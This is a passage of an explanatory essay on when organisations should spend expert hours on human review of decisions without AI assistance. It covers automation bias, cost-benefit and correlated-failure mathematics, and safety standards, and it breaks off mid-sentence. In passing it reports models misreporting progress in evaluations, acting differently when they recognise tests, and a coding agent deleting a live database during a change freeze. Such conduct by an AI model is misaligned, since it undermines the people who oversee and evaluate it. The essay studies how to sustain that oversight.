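# Deciding which oversight decisions warrant costly unassisted human review

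## What unassisted review is and why it has to be rationed

Unassisted review means having a person judge a case from the original material, without summaries, scores or advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Many organisations now have to decide when to use it, because AI reads and grades things their staff must approve, such as medical scans, software changes, benefit claims and tests of other AI systems. Each approval is an oversight decision, meaning a decision to approve, block, correct or investigate something that a system or another person has done or proposes to do. An unassisted reviewer may notice a mistake that both the AI and the people relying on it missed. But unassisted reviewers are slow, expensive and, on some tasks, less accurate than the AI, so an organisation can do only a limited amount of this review and has to choose which decisions receive it.

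### One report, three reviews

A safety officer at an AI company might have to accept or reject an evaluation report on a new model's attempts at a set of hacking tasks. The report's conclusion is that the model completes too few of the tasks to need extra safeguards. An AI tool has read the report and the transcripts, which are step-by-step logs of what the model did in each attempt. It has written a one-page summary and scored the report 9 out of 10. In this example, the conclusion is wrong. A bug in the test software stopped the model from using its tools in a fifth of the attempts, so the low pass rate is partly due to the bug.

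The case is invented, but the set-up is ordinary. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it infeasible to search every transcript by hand for cheating on its tests, and used AI reviewers to help. According to *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute's evaluations generate thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long, and average pass rates can hide important nuances. AISI explains elsewhere that transcripts can show whether a model misreported its progress and why it failed, including bugs and refusals that hide what it can do.

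In assisted review, the officer sees AI output about the case before or while judging it. She reads a summary with the pass rate, the score and a few extracts the tool picked, and may check some of those extracts against the report. She learns of the bug if the tool flagged it or if she happens to open an affected transcript.

In judgment-first review, the reviewer records a view before seeing the AI's. She reads the report and the transcripts with the AI's summary and score hidden, then writes "accept" or "reject" with her reasons. After that, she sees the AI's output and may change her decision. The file holds both views, so an auditor can count how often they differ and see which way her decision changed.

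In unassisted review, the reviewer starts from the same material but never sees the tool's output. She also chooses for herself which transcripts to read, because a list of "interesting" ones from the tool would already be advice. If anyone compares her verdict with the tool's, a colleague does it afterwards.

Organisations made much the same distinction between human checkers before AI was involved. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) contrasts sequential review, where one person checks another's decision, with parallel review, where two people assess the case without knowing each other's answer. Assisted review is roughly sequential review with a machine going first, while unassisted review is roughly parallel review.

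### Too much weight and too little

People can give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, which is called automation bias, or less, which is called automation neglect. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as over-reliance on automated outputs combined with a tendency to discount information that contradicts them. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) defines the two errors as over-weighting and under-weighting the AI's information relative to one's own.

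In a made-up example, the officer reads the report and puts the odds that it is sound at 1 to 3, or 25%. The tool then recommends acceptance, which it has done four times as often for sound reports as for unsound ones. If its evidence is separate from hers, she should multiply her odds by four, which gives 4 to 3, or 57%. With automation bias, she might count the recommendation twice, multiply by sixteen and reach 84%. With automation neglect, she might give it half weight, multiply by two (the square root of four) and reach 40%.

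An officer can also make the mistake that Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect, which is treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they overlap. Suppose the tool read the same pages as the officer and used only the information the officer had already used. Its recommendation then adds little, and the right answer stays near 25%, although the multiplication still gives 57%. Even an officer who weighs the tool's accuracy perfectly can still count the same evidence twice.

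Both errors occur in practice. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists they tested gave too little weight to the AI's view and also treated it as independent of their own. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) likewise finds that people hold on to their first assessments even though the AI is often more accurate. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiology experiment, told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) that the field is "stuck between distrust and dependence".

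A second check is useful because it fails on different cases from the first, and reading the AI's verdict beforehand can undermine this in two ways. One is anchoring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out, in a review of earlier research, that people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The other, which seems harder to guard against, is that a summary directs the officer's attention towards some pages and away from others. She can decide to distrust the score, but if the summary omits the bug, nothing prompts her to look for it. In the worst case she signs whatever the tool recommends, so the system in effect makes a decision that is formally hers. EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this.

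How much independence a reviewer loses by seeing the machine's verdict first is still partly conjecture. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, treats independence as a property of a particular person paired with a particular machine, and one that declines with exposure. It predicts that reviewers will more often miss the same things as the machine when they see its verdict first, and says that an experiment in which the order made no measurable difference would refute this. The paper reports no experiment testing the prediction and calls the existing support indirect.

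### What it costs

The most obvious reason to ration unassisted review is that it takes many expert hours. Suppose the officer's report rests on 2,000 transcripts of 30 pages, and she needs two minutes a page. Reading them all would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, so she has to sample. If the bug spoiled a fifth of the transcripts, reading ten at random takes ten hours and gives her an 89% chance of opening at least one spoiled transcript. But if the model misreported its progress in just two of the 2,000 runs, reading a hundred transcripts takes a hundred hours and gives her only about a 10% chance of opening one of the two, and she would still have to recognize the misreport. Unassisted reading therefore suits common faults that the AI misses, but is a poor way to find rare ones.

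Unassisted review also delays the decision while the reviewer reads. That may be tolerable for a model release, but not when a computer is leaking data to an attacker. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that organisations will remove a human approval step if it holds up a system that works in seconds. They can avoid the delay by reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards, but EDPS notes that the harm may already have happened by then.

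Then there are decisions wrongly blocked. A reviewer who can reject bad reports can also reject good ones, and how often she should risk it depends on what each mistake costs. Agarwal and colleagues model a radiologist's choice with one cost for a false alarm and another for a missed disease. Carried over to the officer, the rule is to block when

odds that the report is unsound > cost of a wrong block ÷ cost of a wrong acceptance.

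If accepting a flawed report is twenty times as bad as blocking a sound one, a reviewer should block once the odds that the report is flawed pass 1 to 20, a probability just under 5%. Most reports near that threshold are sound, so a cautious reviewer who follows the rule correctly will hold up a lot of good work, and those blocks are not a sign of incompetence.

Unassisted review can be less accurate, a drawback that advocates of human review tend to mention least. In the radiology experiment, a 2019 algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the 227 professionals, judged against the pooled opinion of five senior radiologists. Where such a gap exists, withholding the AI's prediction deprives reviewers of good information. But showing it to them does not guarantee better accuracy, since Agarwal and colleagues found no improvement on average when radiologists had the predictions. The fair comparison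 is between unassisted review and assisted review as people actually do it, including their mistakes in weighing the AI's predictions.

Finally, reviewers who regularly work with AI may become worse at working without it. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which clinicians' unaided tumour detection fell by 6% within three months of the introduction of AI support. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends scheduled unaided practice, with regular tests of how many planted faults the reviewer catches alone. Rationing makes this harder, because an organisation that saves unassisted review for its gravest decisions gives its reviewers almost no practice. Some hours therefore have to go to routine cases, even though unassisted review adds little there beyond the practice.

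Practice may not fully restore an officer's independence from the AI. An officer who has read a thousand AI summaries has probably learned from them what counts as a finding and which sections of a report she can skip, and she keeps those habits when the tool is switched off. Bengio and colleagues report some evidence for this concern: when people wrote with a chatbot's help, both the text and their own opinions moved towards the opinions the model suggested. That result concerns opinions rather than fault-finding, and it leaves open how long the shift lasts. Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that extended use of AI wears down the capacities an overseer needs. An organisation therefore has to measure whether an officer's errors are independent of the AI's, because working unassisted doesn't guarantee that they are.

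### Four criteria for spending the hours

Four features of a decision are the main candidates for justifying these costs.

1. Irreversibility is the degree to which the harm from a wrong decision remains once people discover the mistake. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is close to the extreme, because the developer cannot call back the copies.
2. Shared errors are errors that two checkers make on the same cases more often than independent checkers would, and the concern here is a reviewer's AI assistant missing just what an earlier AI check missed. A forum critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, raises this about the safety tests of a model from the company Anthropic: the AI evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.
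3. Decisions about AI systems themselves, such as whether to release, retrain or replace one, may deserve separate treatment because the assisting AI may be the system under review or a close relative of it. Anthropic used its model Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluation, and acknowledged the risk in doing so, according to another forum post, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*.
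4. Low verifiability means that no cheap and reliable test, independent of the assisting AI, can show whether the decision was right. Whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well in use is a decision of this kind, since models increasingly recognise tests and act differently in them.

People easily misjudge whether an action can be reversed and whether an error can be verified. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* records that a platform snapshot restored the data. The case still became a standard warning about irreversible actions, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it that way. The same paper reports that early in 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that does not exist, and that such an error is almost impossible to recognise inside the document.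 The error is nevertheless highly verifiable, because a literature search can settle whether the work exists. Such cases call for that search, and an expert reading the paper unaided would add very little.

Li and colleagues prove that if two runs of a system leave identical records but only one has strayed from its goal, no monitor that reads only the record can be right about both, because the same input yields the same answer. Their proof is about machines, but the same logic applies to the safety officer, because taking away the AI's summary adds nothing to the transcripts. Low verifiability therefore removes the easier alternative to human judgment and may also leave the human with nothing better to judge from.

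The published scheme closest to these criteria, in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses five properties of an action: how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone can reverse it, how quickly it must happen, whether an independent test exists, and whether an adversary can influence it. It ranks reversibility first and always reserves retraining or replacing a model for people. The framework rests on reasoning and leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds. For severe or hard-to-reverse actions, it calls for judgment-first approval, which loses less accuracy than hiding the AI's view from the reviewer altogether.

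Whichever of these features a decision has, an organisation still has to ask two questions. Where does unassisted review catch enough extra errors, compared with assisted or judgment-first review, to justify its hours, delays and wrongful blocks? And where is it so weak that an organisation should drop it and use the hours elsewhere, even if the law still requires a person in the process?

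## When theory says an unaided second reviewer is worth the cost

A second, unassisted reviewer can help only where assisted review has failed. Suppose the AI company from the earlier example sends a colleague every report that the safety officer accepted with her AI tool's help, and he reviews each one unassisted. At best, he can agree with her about the sound reports and catch some escapes, which are errors that passed a check undetected, in the flawed ones. The company pays for all of his reviews but benefits only from those of flawed reports, so it needs to know how many reports are flawed and how many of those he would catch.

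### The cost-benefit test

Six quantities decide whether the extra review pays:

- p is the chance that a decision which passed assisted review is wrong.
- d is the conditional catch rate, the chance that unassisted review catches an error that assisted review has already missed.
- L is the loss that a catch avoids.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the chance that the colleague objects to a sound decision.
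- D is the cost of a false alarm.
- c is the cost of the review itself.

The colleague catches a real error with probability p × d, and each catch saves L. He objects to a sound decision with probability (1 − p) × f, and each of those objections costs D. The company pays c every time. The review is therefore worth adding when

p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·D + c.

Take 1,000 accepted reports, with p = 0.02, L = $1 million, f = 0.1, D = $2,000 and c = $1,500. Twenty of the reports are wrong. If d is 0.3, the colleague catches six of them and saves $6 million. He also objects to 98 of the 980 sound reports, which costs $196,000, and his readings cost $1.5 million. The company comes out about $4.3 million ahead. If d is only 0.05, he catches one wrong report at the same total cost and the company loses about $700,000. The break-even value is

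d = ((1 − p)·f·D + c) ÷ (p·L) = $1,696 ÷ $20,000 ≈ 0.085,

so he has to catch roughly one escape in twelve.

The break-even rises quickly as the stakes fall. With L at $100,000, the colleague would have to catch 85% of the escapes, and below about $85,000 even a perfect reviewer would cost more than he saved. (L is higher for an irreversible decision, because finding the error later recovers less of the loss.) The break-even also rises if cheaper checks run first. If an automatic test removed half of the twenty wrong reports, the colleague would need a d of about 0.17. The formula applies to any checker, human or not. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concedes that the need for an independent check does not show that a person must do it, and that conventional analysis software can provide the independence for the kinds of fault it covers. Human review then has to save more than it costs on the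 errors that remain.

The test compares the review with doing nothing more, and a reviewer can pass it without reading anything. If the colleague objected to one report in ten by rolling a ten-sided die, d and f would both be 0.1, which is above break-even. He would pass because a false alarm costs only a tenth of the $20,000 expected loss on each accepted report. The company would therefore do better still by holding every report for the same investigation that settles his objections, if it had the staff. Unless investigators are scarce, accepting reports by default makes sense only if a false alarm costs more than about $20,400. With D at $25,000, the break-even rises to just under 0.2, so a reviewer with d = 0.3 would still pass but one who rolled the die would fail.

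An average loss can mislead too. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) point out that a method can be efficient at finding small faults and very inefficient at finding large ones. Suppose nine escapes in ten cost $10,000 each and the tenth costs $9.91 million, so L still averages $1 million. A reviewer who catches a third of the small ones and none of the large ones has a d of 0.3 but saves $60 per report, not $6,000. Where losses vary this much, d has to be the share of the loss that the reviewer prevents rather than the share of errors caught.

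### Why the conditional catch rate is lower than it looks

A reviewer's general record is a poor guide to d, because the errors that reach him are ones someone else has already missed, and these tend to be harder to spot than average.

The mathematics comes from work on critical software. Engineers hoped that if several teams wrote the same program separately and each output was decided by vote, the versions would rarely fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that separately written versions fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. They illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, where the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses.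 They actually do so in 26% (half of 0.4² plus half of 0.6²), although nothing connects them except the condition they share. The gap can be far larger in software. For one pattern of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee thought plausible, pushing the failure rate below one in a billion took seventeen versions, whereas five would have been enough if failures were independent.

Their result concerns versions written by one population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions built by different methods, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* applies it to a builder, who produces the work, and a verifier, who checks it. For a given case, call the builder's chance of making an error b, and the verifier's chance of missing that error t. If the two are independent once the case is fixed, then over all cases

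escape probability = E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E means the average over cases. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when builder and verifier struggle with the same cases, zero when their difficulties are unrelated, and negative when the verifier is strongest where the builder is weakest.

Suppose 90% of an organisation's cases are easy, with a builder error rate of b = 0.01 and a verifier miss rate of t = 0.05, and 10% are hard, with b = 0.2 and t = 0.6. The average rates are 2.9% for b and 10.5% for t. Multiplying these averages gives a predicted escape rate of about 0.30%. The true rate is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 1.245%. The difference, about three quarters of all escapes, is the covariance between b and t.

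*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring this with a coincident-failure ratio, the observed escape rate divided by the rate expected under independence. A ratio of 1 means that the builder and verifier fail independently, and here it is about 4.1. Dividing the verifier's miss rate on the builder's own errors (43%) by its miss rate on errors planted evenly across the cases (10.5%) gives the same number. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a similar excess among AI-written programs, where at least two versions failed on 429 inputs, about 3.7 times the 115 expected under independence.

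Suppose the verifier in this example is assisted review, and an unassisted reviewer checks what it accepts. Hard cases make up 10% of the workload but 96% of the escapes. The table lists four possible unassisted reviewers, assuming that, on any given case, each one's misses are independent of the earlier misses.

| Unassisted reviewer | Misses on easy cases | Misses on hard cases | Catch rate on errors planted evenly | d |
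|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same profile as assisted review | 5% | 60% | 89.5% | 42% |
| Nearly blind on hard cases | 5% | 95% | 86% | 8% |
| Equally good on every case | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Best on hard cases | 50% | 20% | 53% | 79% |

The reviewer who catches 86% of evenly planted errors would look excellent in most tests but isn't worth his fee. About 1.3% of accepted decisions are wrong in this example, which puts the break-even near 0.13 at the earlier costs. The best of the four reviewers would look terrible because he misses half of the easy errors. Littlewood and colleagues prove the general rule that a second check is more likely than usual to miss an error that the first check missed if and only if the errors' difficulty for one check covaries positively with their difficulty for the other.

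The top row also applies when another officer repeats the assisted review with the same tool. Her catch rate falls from 89.5% on evenly planted errors to 42% on errors the first officer missed, even if the difficulty of the case is the only reason their misses overlap. If the tool omits the same page from its summary both times and she relies on the summary, d is zero for any error on that page.

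Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, documents a real system with a d of zero. His pipeline compared two public catalogues of objects in orbit and calculated seven counts twice, once in Python and once by querying a database. The two methods agreed on all seven, but three were wrong. In the worst case, both methods counted 932 objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other as no longer in orbit, while the best later estimate was 220. Both methods used the same definitions of the catalogue's status codes, which treated a spacecraft whose record ended in a docking as still in orbit. For the Gemini 8 mission, one catalogue closed its record when the craft docked with its target vehicle and the other recorded the landing, so the software counted a contradiction even though both records were correct.

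Recalculating from those definitions could not have exposed that mistake. Rovai found it by going back to the catalogue's own documentation, a step that unassisted review is supposed to force. But his first correction, 261, was also wrong, because he had misread two more codes. He then asked AI models to write an independent check of the original count, and 72 of 75 attempts reproduced the faulty number. The case shows that checkers can use different tools and still not be independent on the point that matters. It covers only one pipeline and one family of errors, so it cannot show how often such failures happen.

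Medical data give a rough idea of how far a person's d can fall below their general accuracy. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses seven clinical data sets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's, then gave a final answer. From its counts, we can calculate how often the unaided answer was right when the final answer was wrong. For knee scans, unaided answers were right 76% of the time overall, but in only 9% of the cases where the final answer was wrong. Across the seven data sets, the share of wrong final answers that followed a correct unaided answer ranges from 4% to 62%, though the 62% is based on only 34 wrong answers.

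These numbers are based on the same clinician's earlier answer, and a fresh reviewer would probably do better. In 238 of the 352 wrong decisions about knees, the radiologist started with a wrong answer, saw a correct one from the AI and still ended up wrong. Another reviewer might not have made that initial mistake. But an organisation that used 76% as its estimate of d for a radiologist would be assuming that the remaining errors are no harder than the rest.

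### When the unaided reviewer is the weaker one

So far a catch has meant that the colleague objects and the company acts on it. It is less obvious that the company should act if he is less accurate than the officer and her tool together. Nitzan and Paroush worked out in 1982 how best to combine yes-or-no opinions from people of different accuracy. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate the result. A voter who is right with probability q should get the weight

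ln(q ÷ (1 − q)),

and the group should choose the answer with the larger total. A voter with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20, one with 70% accuracy gets 0.85, and one who guesses gets zero. The rule assumes that the voters err independently, that the two answers are equally likely beforehand, and that everyone's accuracy is known. It also treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad.

With only two voters, the one with the larger weight always wins. If assisted review is right 90% of the time and the unassisted reviewer 70%, the best policy is always to follow assisted review, so the unassisted reviewer never changes an answer. Two equally accurate voters can outvote one who is right 90% of the time only if each is right more than 75% of the time.

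The weaker reviewer's opinion still carries information. Assisted review alone has 9 to 1 odds of being right. If he agrees with it, the odds rise to 21 to 1, or a 95% probability. If he disagrees, they fall to 27 to 7, or 79%. That drop doesn't help an organisation that can only accept or reject, because assisted review is still likely to be right. It is useful if the organisation has other options, such as holding the decision, running a new test or escalating to someone with more time. In this example, the two reviewers disagree in 34% of cases, and those cases contain 70% of assisted review's mistakes.

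The weaker reviewer can also change the decision when the stakes are unequal. *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* (2015) describes a version of the weighted vote with an added threshold. Suppose accepting a flawed report is five times as bad as blocking a sound one. The company should then block a report once the odds of a flaw pass 1 to 5. After assisted review accepts a report, the odds are 1 to 9, low enough to let it through. An objection from the 70% reviewer raises them to 7 to 27, slightly more than 1 to 4, so the company should now block it.

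Berend and Kontorovich regard independence as the only truly restrictive assumption, since the base rate of each answer is easy to estimate from data. But the base rate matters a lot in practice. With the figures from the cost-benefit test, the colleague objects to 104 of every thousand reports, and only six of those are flawed. About 94% of his objections are false alarms, even though he is well worth having as a reviewer. Anyone who reversed a decision each time he objected would soon stop listening to him, so an objection should start an inquiry rather than decide the outcome.

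Eckhardt and Lee point out that a system that detects a disagreement can pass control to a higher authority. They left this option out of their analysis because they had applications such as flight control in mind and conservatively assumed that no authority could step in adequately. A decision on whether to accept an evaluation report can usually wait a few days, so a disagreement about the report is more useful than a disagreement between two flight computers.

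The voting rule uses one accuracy figure per person, but a reviewer who is weaker overall may be stronger on a recognisable kind of case, and there his objection should win. Much depends on recognising those cases. Campagner and colleagues prove that if the AI is more accurate overall and nobody overrules an answer on which human and AI agree, the pair is more accurate than either alone only when the human's overrides are right more often than wrong. In the knee data, the final decision followed the radiologist against the AI 440 times and was right 202 times (46%), so the overrides did net harm. In one set of bowel examinations, where the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI, overrides of the AI were right 79% of the time.

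Campagner and colleagues also cite other researchers' proof that a rule based only on overall accuracy generally cannot make the pair perform better than both members. So whoever settles a disagreement needs the reviewer's reasons as well as his verdict. If the reviewer writes "reject, the tool calls fail in these four transcripts," an investigator can check that in minutes, and the reviewer's average accuracy then hardly matters.

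### When the review is too weak to keep

An organisation should drop unassisted review if no result would change what it does. This happens when the release has already gone ahead, when a manager intends to approve whatever the reviewer finds, or when the organisation always follows the AI's verdict over the reviewer's. It also happens when the material doesn't contain the answer, as with the identical records in Li and colleagues' proof. A catch counts towards d only if the decision changes. If managers act on a quarter of the colleague's correct objections, his d falls from 0.3 to 0.075, which is below the break-even of 0.085 in the original example. Giving him real authority to stop a decision would then help more than giving him more hours.

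It should also drop the review if d is below break-even, which can be true for one kind of error and not another. At $150 an hour, the $1,500 in the test pays for reading ten transcripts, as in the officer's example. The colleague cannot catch a fault in a transcript he never opens, so d is at most 0.89 for the software bug and at most 0.01 for the misreport in two of the 2,000 runs. Reading a hundred transcripts raises the limit for the misreport to about 0.1, but it costs $15,000 and raises the break-even to 0.76, so the money is better spent on a targeted search or a new test.

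### Estimating p and d

The obvious objection is that organisations rarely know p or d. An escape is an error nobody noticed, so the records of a failing process can look the same as those of a good one.

Planting errors can help an organisation estimate d. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends mixing sound cases with cases that have known flaws, some made by the builder and some planted by other people. It also recommends reporting the results separately for each class of fault and measuring again whenever anyone changes a model. To estimate d, the company could plant flaws in reports, put them through assisted review as usual, and pass the ones that survive to unassisted reviewers among their ordinary work. The test needs to use surviving flaws because the reviewer in the table with a d of 8% caught 86% of evenly planted errors, and his weakness would show only on flaws that assisted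 review had missed.

The test needs a manageable number of flaws. If unassisted reviewers catch none of 34 planted flaws that survived assisted review, the company can be 95% confident that d is below 0.085. At $1,500 a reading, the test costs $51,000, compared with $1.5 million for reviewing a thousand reports. If assisted review misses 10.5% of planted flaws, the company must plant about 320 to get 34 survivors. If it plants the harder kind, 60% of which get past assisted review, it needs about 57.

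Planted flaws show how often a check misses an error but not how often real errors arise, so to estimate p the company has to audit a random sample of accepted decisions as thoroughly as it can. If it finds six wrong in 300, p is probably between 0.7% and 4.3%, which puts the break-even d between 0.24 and 0.04. That range is wide but may be good enough. A reviewer with d = 0.3 is worth the cost anywhere in it, while one with d = 0.05 is worth it only if p is above about 3.4%.

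Partial knowledge can also help. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* considers a safety system with one software channel and one hardware channel, and derives a cautious upper limit on joint failure from the software's average failure rate and how difficulty varies for the hardware. A crude version of this limit applies to the example with easy and hard cases. If the builder errs in 2.9% of cases and assisted review never misses more than 60% of the errors in any type of case, escapes cannot exceed 1.74% of cases, whatever the covariance.

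The company could also skip the separate estimates, since the test depends only on p × d, the rate at which unassisted review finds real errors in accepted work. In the original example, one confirmed catch in about 590 reviews is enough to break even. But measuring this rate directly is expensive. Even a good reviewer with d = 0.3 would make only about three catches in 500 reviews, and those reviews would cost $750,000. Planted errors are much cheaper, so it would be sensible to start with them.

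The voting rule must also account for small samples. A reviewer who has been right in all five of his cases has an estimated accuracy of 100%, so the formula gives him infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich show that no voting rule is best for every possible set of unknown accuracies. For short records they analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half, which avoids infinite weights but cannot make full use of one outstanding expert.

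The harder problem is that people plant only the errors they can think of. Nobody on Rovai's project could have planted a misread status code while they all believed the reading was correct. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, which proposes the method but has not tried it, notes that the ratio is only as good as the cases used to measure it, and recommends keeping those cases secret and rotating them in case an adversary learns to pass them. Reviewers who suspect a test may also read more carefully than usual. The most realistic test errors are probably real ones that earlier reviews missed and that came to light later, for example through a customer complaint or a failed replication, but there are few of those, and they leave out every error that is still hidden. An estimate of d from planted errors is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, and a reviewer who barely exceeds break-even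 on them probably falls short of it on real work.

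## How safety standards match independent checking to risk

Engineers who build chemical plants, aircraft and spacecraft had to ration independent checking long before AI tools could read reports. They rarely knew how many errors their first check missed or how many a second would catch. Their standards therefore start from how bad a failure would be, which is easier to judge, and require a checker further removed from the work as the consequences get worse.

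### How far removed the checker must be

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic systems that keep machinery safe, such as a controller that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Before anyone is exposed to the hazard, an assessor must judge whether the system is safe enough and recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. The text for the first edition (IEC, 1997) set out how to choose that assessor.

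The choice starts from one of two ratings. The first is the consequence of a failure, rated from A to D, which applies while engineers analyse hazards and when they install, run, modify and dismantle the system. The second is the safety integrity level, a reliability target from 1 to 4, which applies while they design and build the system. A rarely used safety function may fail on up to one demand in ten at level 1, and on no more than one in 10,000 at level 4. If a system has several safety functions, the highest level among them applies. The two scales are separate but lead to the same four requirements.

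| Consequence of a failure | Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| A: minor injury | 1 | Independent person |
| B: serious permanent injury, or one death | 2 | Independent person, or independent department |
| C: several deaths | 3 | Independent department, or independent organisation |
| D: very many deaths | 4 | Independent organisation |

An independent organisation has its own management and resources, and a separate unit of the same company can qualify. In the two middle rows, the stricter option is more appropriate when the team has little experience with similar designs, or when the design is complex, novel or non-standard. Consequence is a rough substitute for L, the loss avoided by catching an error, and novelty for p, the chance that an error is still there. The assessor also has to be competent, but nothing in the table corresponds to d,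 the chance that the assessor catches an error others missed.

The levels are strong recommendations, but a team may use a less independent assessor if it writes down why. An auditor can later see where the team did this and judge whether its reasons were good. The 2010 edition keeps the same three grades, according to Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*.

DO-178C, the guidance for software on aircraft, requires independent checking for particular tasks. A separate safety assessment first assigns the software one of five levels, from A, the most critical, to E, according to the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. The developer then has to meet a list of objectives for that level, such as showing that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. Level E has no objectives. At higher levels, more objectives must be met "with independence", which the glossary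 defines as verification by someone other than the developer of the item. A tool may replace that person if it does an equivalent job.

Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reconstructed the argument behind each level. Thirteen objectives require independent checking at level B but not at level C, including the accuracy of algorithms and several measures of how thoroughly the tests cover the code. Twelve of the thirteen already apply at level C, and level B adds only seven new objectives. When the stakes are higher, therefore, the change is mostly that someone other than the developer must do checks that the developer could do alone at the lower level.

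Published counts of the objectives that must be met with independence differ slightly. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists 5, 8, 21 and 33 at levels D, C, B and A, while another common count is 2, 5, 18 and 30. Both counts rise by 3 from D to C, 13 from C to B and 12 from B to A, so the big increases come at the two levels where a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

Nobody has published a derivation of those steps. Holloway and Graydon report that the committee behind DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed little on the reasons and even less on why an objective starts at one level and not another. The tiers are negotiated judgements, and their long use in aviation shows that an industry can work with them, but not how many errors the independence itself catches.

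Matching checking to risk also depends on rating the software correctly, which engineers do outside DO-178C. Holloway and Graydon point out that wrongly rating critical software at level D makes errors more likely to go undetected, while wrongly rating harmless software at level A wastes resources. Organisations that let an AI tool sort decisions into tiers should worry about the first mistake. If the tool fails to detect why a decision is dangerous, it will probably rate the decision as routine, and no unassisted reviewer will receive it.

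### Money, management and technical judgment

IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems and software, distinguishes three kinds of independence from the developer, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists as technical, managerial and financial. The paper notes that only a checker with all three counts as doing independent verification and validation. Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means that they can choose what to examine and report what they find without the developer's permission. Financial independence means that the developer doesn't control their budget.

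The safety officer's colleague might have the first without the other two. He can read the transcripts with an open mind and still work for the manager who wants the model released. Or he might report to someone else but be paid by the release team, which can then end an awkward review by letting the money run out. Neither problem shows up when a company tests how well its reviewers spot planted errors, because nobody is under pressure to ignore those.

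NASA goes further and has a separate facility in West Virginia for this work. The agency can't send its analysts to every project, so it selects three groups of projects under its software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2. The first is Category 1 projects, which are the largest and most important and include human spaceflight. The second is Category 2 projects whose payloads fall in either of the two risk classes with the least tolerance for failure. The third is any project the agency's chief of safety and mission assurance picks. Within a selected project, the analysts concentrate on the software functions they rate as riskiest.

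The third route is also useful for AI oversight. Any written rule will miss some dangerous decisions, so somebody outside the project needs the authority to add them. That person should probably be able to add decisions more easily than remove them, because a project under time pressure has a strong incentive to ask for exemptions.

### Allowing for failures that checkers share

Separate departments and budgets still leave some shared causes of failure, and engineers have two simple ways to allow for them. The first comes from hardware. Suppose two pressure sensors each fail on 1% of demands, and either one can shut the valve. If they failed independently, both would fail on one demand in 10,000, or 0.01%. But a single power cut or a batch of bad parts can disable both together. The beta factor, written β, is the share of each sensor's failures that have such a common cause. The chance that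 both sensors fail, where q is the failure rate of one, is then roughly

β·q + ((1 − β)·q)².

With q at 1% and β at 10%, this is 0.1% from common causes plus 0.0081% from coincidence, or about 0.108% in total, which is about eleven times the figure for independent sensors. Adding a third sensor of the same kind removes nearly all of the coincidences but none of the common causes, so the total only falls to about 0.1%. Engineers cannot get below β·q by adding more sensors, so redundancy can reduce the failure probability of a single sensor by at most a factor of 1/β, which is ten here.

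Part 6 of IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating β in hardware. Engineers score points for measures such as physical separation and different technologies, and the total gives a β between 0.5% and 10%. No comparable checklist exists for people who read AI summaries, but the same limit applies to them. If an AI summary leaves out the bug in the test software, having a third officer read that summary adds little protection, just as a third sensor adds little when all three share a power supply.

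The second allowance concerns people. THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, comes from Sandia National Laboratories' 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. An analyst estimates the chance that a person fails at a task when nothing earlier affects him. If an earlier task has failed, the analyst raises that chance according to one of five levels of dependence. He judges the level by how closely the two tasks are related in function, place and time.

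The handbook gives a separate equation for each level. For low, moderate and high dependence they are (1 + 19k)/20, (1 + 6k)/7 and (1 + k)/2. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are versions of one formula:

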